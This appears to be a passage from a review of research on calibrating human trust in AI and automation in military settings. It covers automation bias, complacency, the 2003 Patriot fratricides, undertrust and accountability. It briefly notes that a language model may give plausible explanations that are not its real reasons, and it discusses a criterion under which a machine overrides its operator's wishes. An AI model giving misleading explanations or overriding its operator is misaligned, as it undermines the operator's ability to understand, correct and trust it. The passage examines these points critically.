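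Explanations may still be useful in other ways. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, reports that explanations do not always raise trust but consistently improve understanding. An operator who understands the manoeuvre a ship was carrying out should find it easier to take over, even if her trust in the ship is no better calibrated.

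### How much of this is new

Miller remarked that little in the HFM-322 design discussion was new or unique to AI. Earlier work largely supports his view. McGuirl and Sarter had tested a confidence display 15 years before the workshop, and designers have long known that false alarms lead crews to ignore warnings.

The recommendation that a system warn its operator when it may fail is old, but it can be much harder to carry out with a trained neural network. The makers of a conventional autopilot know when it should warn the pilot because they can list the speeds and altitudes at which it works, while the makers of a neural network may not know where it will fail. Explanations have changed too. A route planner that displays its fuel calculation is showing the calculation it used, but a language model may give plausible reasons that are not why it gave its answer. Old advice can also be worth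 repeating if designers have not followed it.

### The relational objection

In their paper for HFM-377, Chiou and Lee argue that giving people information to calibrate their trust will not be enough in the long run. People doing open-ended work, such as planning an operation, have to make hard decisions under uncertainty, whatever the machine tells them. More information can also do harm, because tired or overwhelmed people may hand both the task and their sense of responsibility to the machine.

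Their alternative is a relational view, which studies the person and the machine as a pair. Its central concept is responsivity, the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. An AI planner that answers within a second may score well on speed and still be unresponsive, if its answer interrupts an officer who is dealing with an emergency. Chiou and Lee propose five criteria:

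- **Ability:** the machine has the information, time, hardware and software it needs, and promptly tells its partner when it does not.
- **Human-centred:** it anticipates its partner's needs and preferences, notices when she has missed a signal, and then acts or alerts her.
- **Collaboration:** it is clear who does what, and the machine takes the initiative when the situation calls for it.
- **Contextualization:** it watches for changes in its surroundings, in the feedback it gets and in its own capabilities.
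- **Prioritization:** it puts shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of its partner's own goals when the two conflict.

The last of these is in some tension with human control. A machine that overrides its operator's wishes to serve the commander may be under the commander's control, but the operator would be wrong to trust it to do what she asks.

The criteria began as 15 issues that the project's own experts listed and then grouped under the five headings. To check them against published research, the team ran 16 database searches and followed up references in key articles. They found 2,981 titles and prioritised 315 for full review. Chiou and Lee report substantial support for every criterion and no literature that identified gaps. The lack of reported gaps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the one search they quote pairs adaptability with trust. Such searches are better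 at finding studies of qualities already on the list than at revealing missing ones.

The team planned to turn the criteria into a scoring rubric and test it on human participants, but had not yet tested it when they wrote the paper. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* describes STAR-SKY, a testbed for studying how to adjust a system's level of autonomy, and includes responsiveness among the qualities that matter. Researchers could use such a testbed to test whether responsivity predicts anything that accuracy and transparency do not.

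Defenders of the informational view can reply that much of the list is about information. A machine that reports a missing resource, alerts its partner to a signal or makes clear who does what is giving her useful information at the right time. HFM-247's dialogue management and working agreements already cover timing and the division of labour. Most of the remaining items concern the machine's need for information about the person. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, which Chiou co-authored with Holder, Huang and others, treats mutual understanding of this kind as transparency in both directions.

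Transparency does not ensure that a system will respond to correction. Suppose an officer tells an AI planner that her convoy must avoid a certain bridge. A transparent planner can explain perfectly why its route uses the bridge, but it will look for another route only if it is also responsive. This is why the HFM-322 design panel valued systems that accept correction.

An experiment could test the two views against each other by giving two groups the same information but letting the machine change its plans in response to only one group. If that group's trust then followed the machine's performance more closely, the result would support the relational view. Some of the participants' requests would have to be mistaken, because a machine that did whatever people asked could win their trust while making the plan worse.

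## Relying too much and relying too little

An operator with an excellent display can still accept a wrong answer without checking the evidence, or ignore a right one. Robert Taylor, who evaluated the Panel's HFM-300 symposium, thought human-autonomy teaming could reduce or worsen overreliance, depending on how people and machines share the work.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output and discount contrary information. Complacency is checking an automated system less because one assumes it is working well. An operator who never opens a drone's raw images, assuming its software labels vehicles correctly, is complacent. An operator who opens an image, sees a red cross on the vehicle's roof and still accepts the software's label "tank" shows automation bias without complacency.

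In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to attention. Complacency appears mainly when people have several things to do at once. They shift their attention from a machine that has worked well so far to tasks that seem to need it more. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had demonstrated this in 1993 with people who flew a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about four fifths. People who had only the engines to watch caught nearly all of them.

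Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which the user misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which the user follows wrong advice despite better evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students performed a simulated flight task with instruments that were always right. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it. In a follow-up study, the same researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to ignoring other information and partly to believing that the aid's judgement was superior.

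Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Adding a second person did not reliably help either, because both people can assume that the machine is right.

### What teaming can change

Taylor argued for teaming because it may keep people engaged, so that they have their own view of the situation when the machine is wrong. An experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) supports the idea. When people temporarily took over a task from the automation and then handed it back, they became better at catching the automation's later failures.

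But Taylor also warned that a badly balanced team creates over-dependence. If the software finds, names and ranks the vehicles, and the operator only presses "approve", she gets no practice at identifying vehicles and soon has no independent opinion to offer. According to *Context Appropriate Human Involvement*, many defence applications are likely to divide functions between people and AI agents. A person given only the final approval has little to contribute to such a team.

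If an operator identifies one vehicle in five by hand to stay involved, and is less accurate than the classifier, the team will make more mistakes on those vehicles. This is worthwhile only if it helps her catch enough of the classifier's errors on the other vehicles, or take over when it fails.

### Experiments on military decisions

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change it. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

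People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected their choices.

If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make some of them more likely to overtrust it. The study can't establish that, because it trained no one and only compared people who already differed in knowledge. Its participants were also members of the public, with no lives at stake. And a person who changes an answer to match a good adviser's may be acting sensibly.

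In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to a robot that gives random advice. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one of them from memory and decided whether to fire a missile at it. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Participants had no record of the robot's performance, so the experiment shows how much people trust an unfamiliar machine when they are unsure of themselves. It is weaker evidence about crews who have worked with a system for months.

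Professional knowledge doesn't fully protect people from relying too much on AI, at least in medicine. In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from a language model. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

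### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a missile hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

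The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and to handle generic threats but not false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing.

The crew's trust was not the only cause. The board also found that the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification transponder was not working. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had little access to the wider air picture. Even a sceptical operator would have had few ways to check the classification within a minute.

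In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It described a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in this war the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, all successfully by the Board's count, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With about 60 batteries deployed, they had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very small error rate could kill allied pilots. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

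### Ignoring a useful system

The same imbalance between friendly and hostile aircraft can also cause undertrust. Suppose, for illustration, that one radar track in 1,000 is a threat, and a warning system detects 99% of threats but also raises an alarm for 1% of harmless tracks. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are threats, and the system detects 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

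An operator who fires at every alarm will mostly destroy friendly aircraft. One who learns that alarms are nearly always false, and stops responding, will miss all 100 threats. The sensible response is to check each alarm. At 30 seconds each, checking all 1,098 alarms takes about nine hours spread over the whole period, whereas checking every track would take 833 hours. The system can save about 99% of the work even though ten out of eleven alarms are false, but operators will find this hard to appreciate after a long run of them.

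Chiou and Lee list reliance and compliance as separate behaviors that trust helps explain. In research on warnings, compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, used more narrowly than usual, means carrying on when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed threats mainly reduce reliance. A designer who wants crews to act on alarms may therefore need to accept a few more misses, which is dangerous if a single miss could sink a ship.

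Visible mistakes can also reduce trust in a system more than they should. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an automated detector. The students trusted the detector at first, but after they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Those who learned why it might make mistakes trusted and used it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

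*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This fits the HFM-322 design panel's preference for systems that people can correct.

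An operator may also have good reasons for ignoring a machine. She may have information it lacks, such as a change to friendly forces' route an hour ago, or consulting it may take more time than it saves. But when she has no such reason, disuse can leave her worse off, as it did the many people who ignored good advice in the experiment on calibrated reliance described earlier.

The harm from undertrust is harder to see than the harm from overtrust. An inquiry will examine an aircraft that a trusted system shot down, but it is much less likely to examine a threat that an ignored system would have detected, or the hours a crew spent on needless checks. An organisation that learns only from inquiries may therefore correct overtrust so strongly that its crews stop using good systems.

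### Why people check reliable systems less

According to the HFM-322 workshop, people check a system less when it is more reliable, and an opponent may exploit this. A made-up example shows how a system can make fewer mistakes while each mistake becomes more likely to get through. It assumes that operators pick outputs at random to check and that each check catches any mistake in the output.

| Illustrative figures for 1,000 outputs | 98% reliable system | 80% reliable system |
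|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 20 | 200 |
| Share of outputs checked | 10% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 2 | 120 |
| Errors that get through | 18 | 80 |
| Chance that any single error gets through | 90% | 40% |

In ordinary use the 98% reliable system is clearly better. It lets through fewer than a quarter as many errors and needs 100 checks instead of 600. Checking it less is also reasonable, because only one check in 50 finds an error, compared with one in five for the other system. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should call people complacent only if they check less often than is ideal. By that standard, a low rate of checking isn't evidence of complacency until someone has worked out the ideal rate.

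An opponent changes the calculation because he can cause errors where they help him most. Each error he causes has a 90% chance of going uncaught with the more reliable system and a 40% chance with the other. He would have to cause about 124 extra errors in each system before the more reliable one had more uncaught errors in total (18 + 0.9 × 124 ≈ 80 + 0.4 × 124), but one may be enough if it hides an attack or marks an allied aircraft as a target.

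Checking everything would waste the benefit of a good system. Operators could instead concentrate on the outputs where an error would do the most harm, and vary their other checks so that an opponent can't predict them. Another method, used in airport security, is to project pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. This keeps screeners looking for threats they would otherwise very rarely see, and lets airports record how many of the projected weapons they find.

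### The chain of trust

An operator who trusts a system is also trusting the commander who approved it for the mission. The commander trusts the testers, and the testers trust what the designers told them about its intended use. This chain can fail even if everyone in it behaves reasonably. If the designers tested the classifier only in clear weather and the commander hears only that it is "95% accurate", the operator will rely on that figure when flying in fog, where it does not apply. The Patriot crew also depended on classification criteria that they had not written.

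Uncertainty can get lost as people pass a conclusion along. A classifier reports a possible missile launcher with 60% confidence, an analyst writes "probable launcher", and a staff officer puts a launcher symbol on the map. The commander then sees the symbol with no sign of the original doubt. The error grows if the same output arrives by two routes and the commander takes it for two independent reports. If the odds were even beforehand, two independent reports of this strength would justify 69% confidence, but two copies of one report justify only 60%. Keeping the original confidence figure and source attached to the symbol would help prevent both mistakes.

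Operators also need to be free to reject a recommendation without blame. Daniele Amoroso, an Italian scholar of international law, has warned that institutions may encourage automation bias. They could do so by blaming operators more for wrongly rejecting a machine's advice than for wrongly accepting it. Suppose the two errors do equal harm, but an officer gets three times as much blame for the first. To minimise her expected blame, she should reject the advice only if she is more than 75% sure it is wrong. If she is 70% sure, she will accept advice she believes is mistaken.

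The incentive can also be to rely too little. If she is blamed three times as much for following wrong advice as for rejecting correct advice, she should reject any advice she thinks has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. Her trust may be perfectly calibrated in both cases, so a better display or more training would not change what she does.

An organisation can hold officers accountable without blaming them for reasonably rejecting a machine's advice. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An organisation could apply this by reviewing how well officers weighed the evidence, whether or not they agreed with the machine.

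Excessive trust can also leave no one clearly accountable. After a wrong strike, the operator can say that she followed the system, the commander that a trained operator had approved the target, and the designers that their software only gave advice, and all of them may be right. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes the opposite injustice, in which the blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest person, who may have had little control over the system.

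The HFM-330 group's account of control fits these problems well. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* describes broad agreement that meaningful human control is necessary, but differing views about what it involves in practice. The group treats control as part of a complex socio-technical system of people, machines and organisations, not as a simple attribute, so a human with a veto is only one part of that system. The Patriot crew had the authority not to fire, but their training, the classification criteria and the missing communications equipment made it unlikely they would use it well.

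If control depends on the whole arrangement, so does an operator's ability to rely on a machine as much as she should, and calibrating her trust is only part of what that requires. The group's report, published by NATO STO, covers planning and control algorithms, deep learning, generative AI and AI distributed across several agents. With distributed AI, a classifier's doubtful output may pass through other machines before anyone sees it, and could come to be treated as certain without an analyst having written anything.
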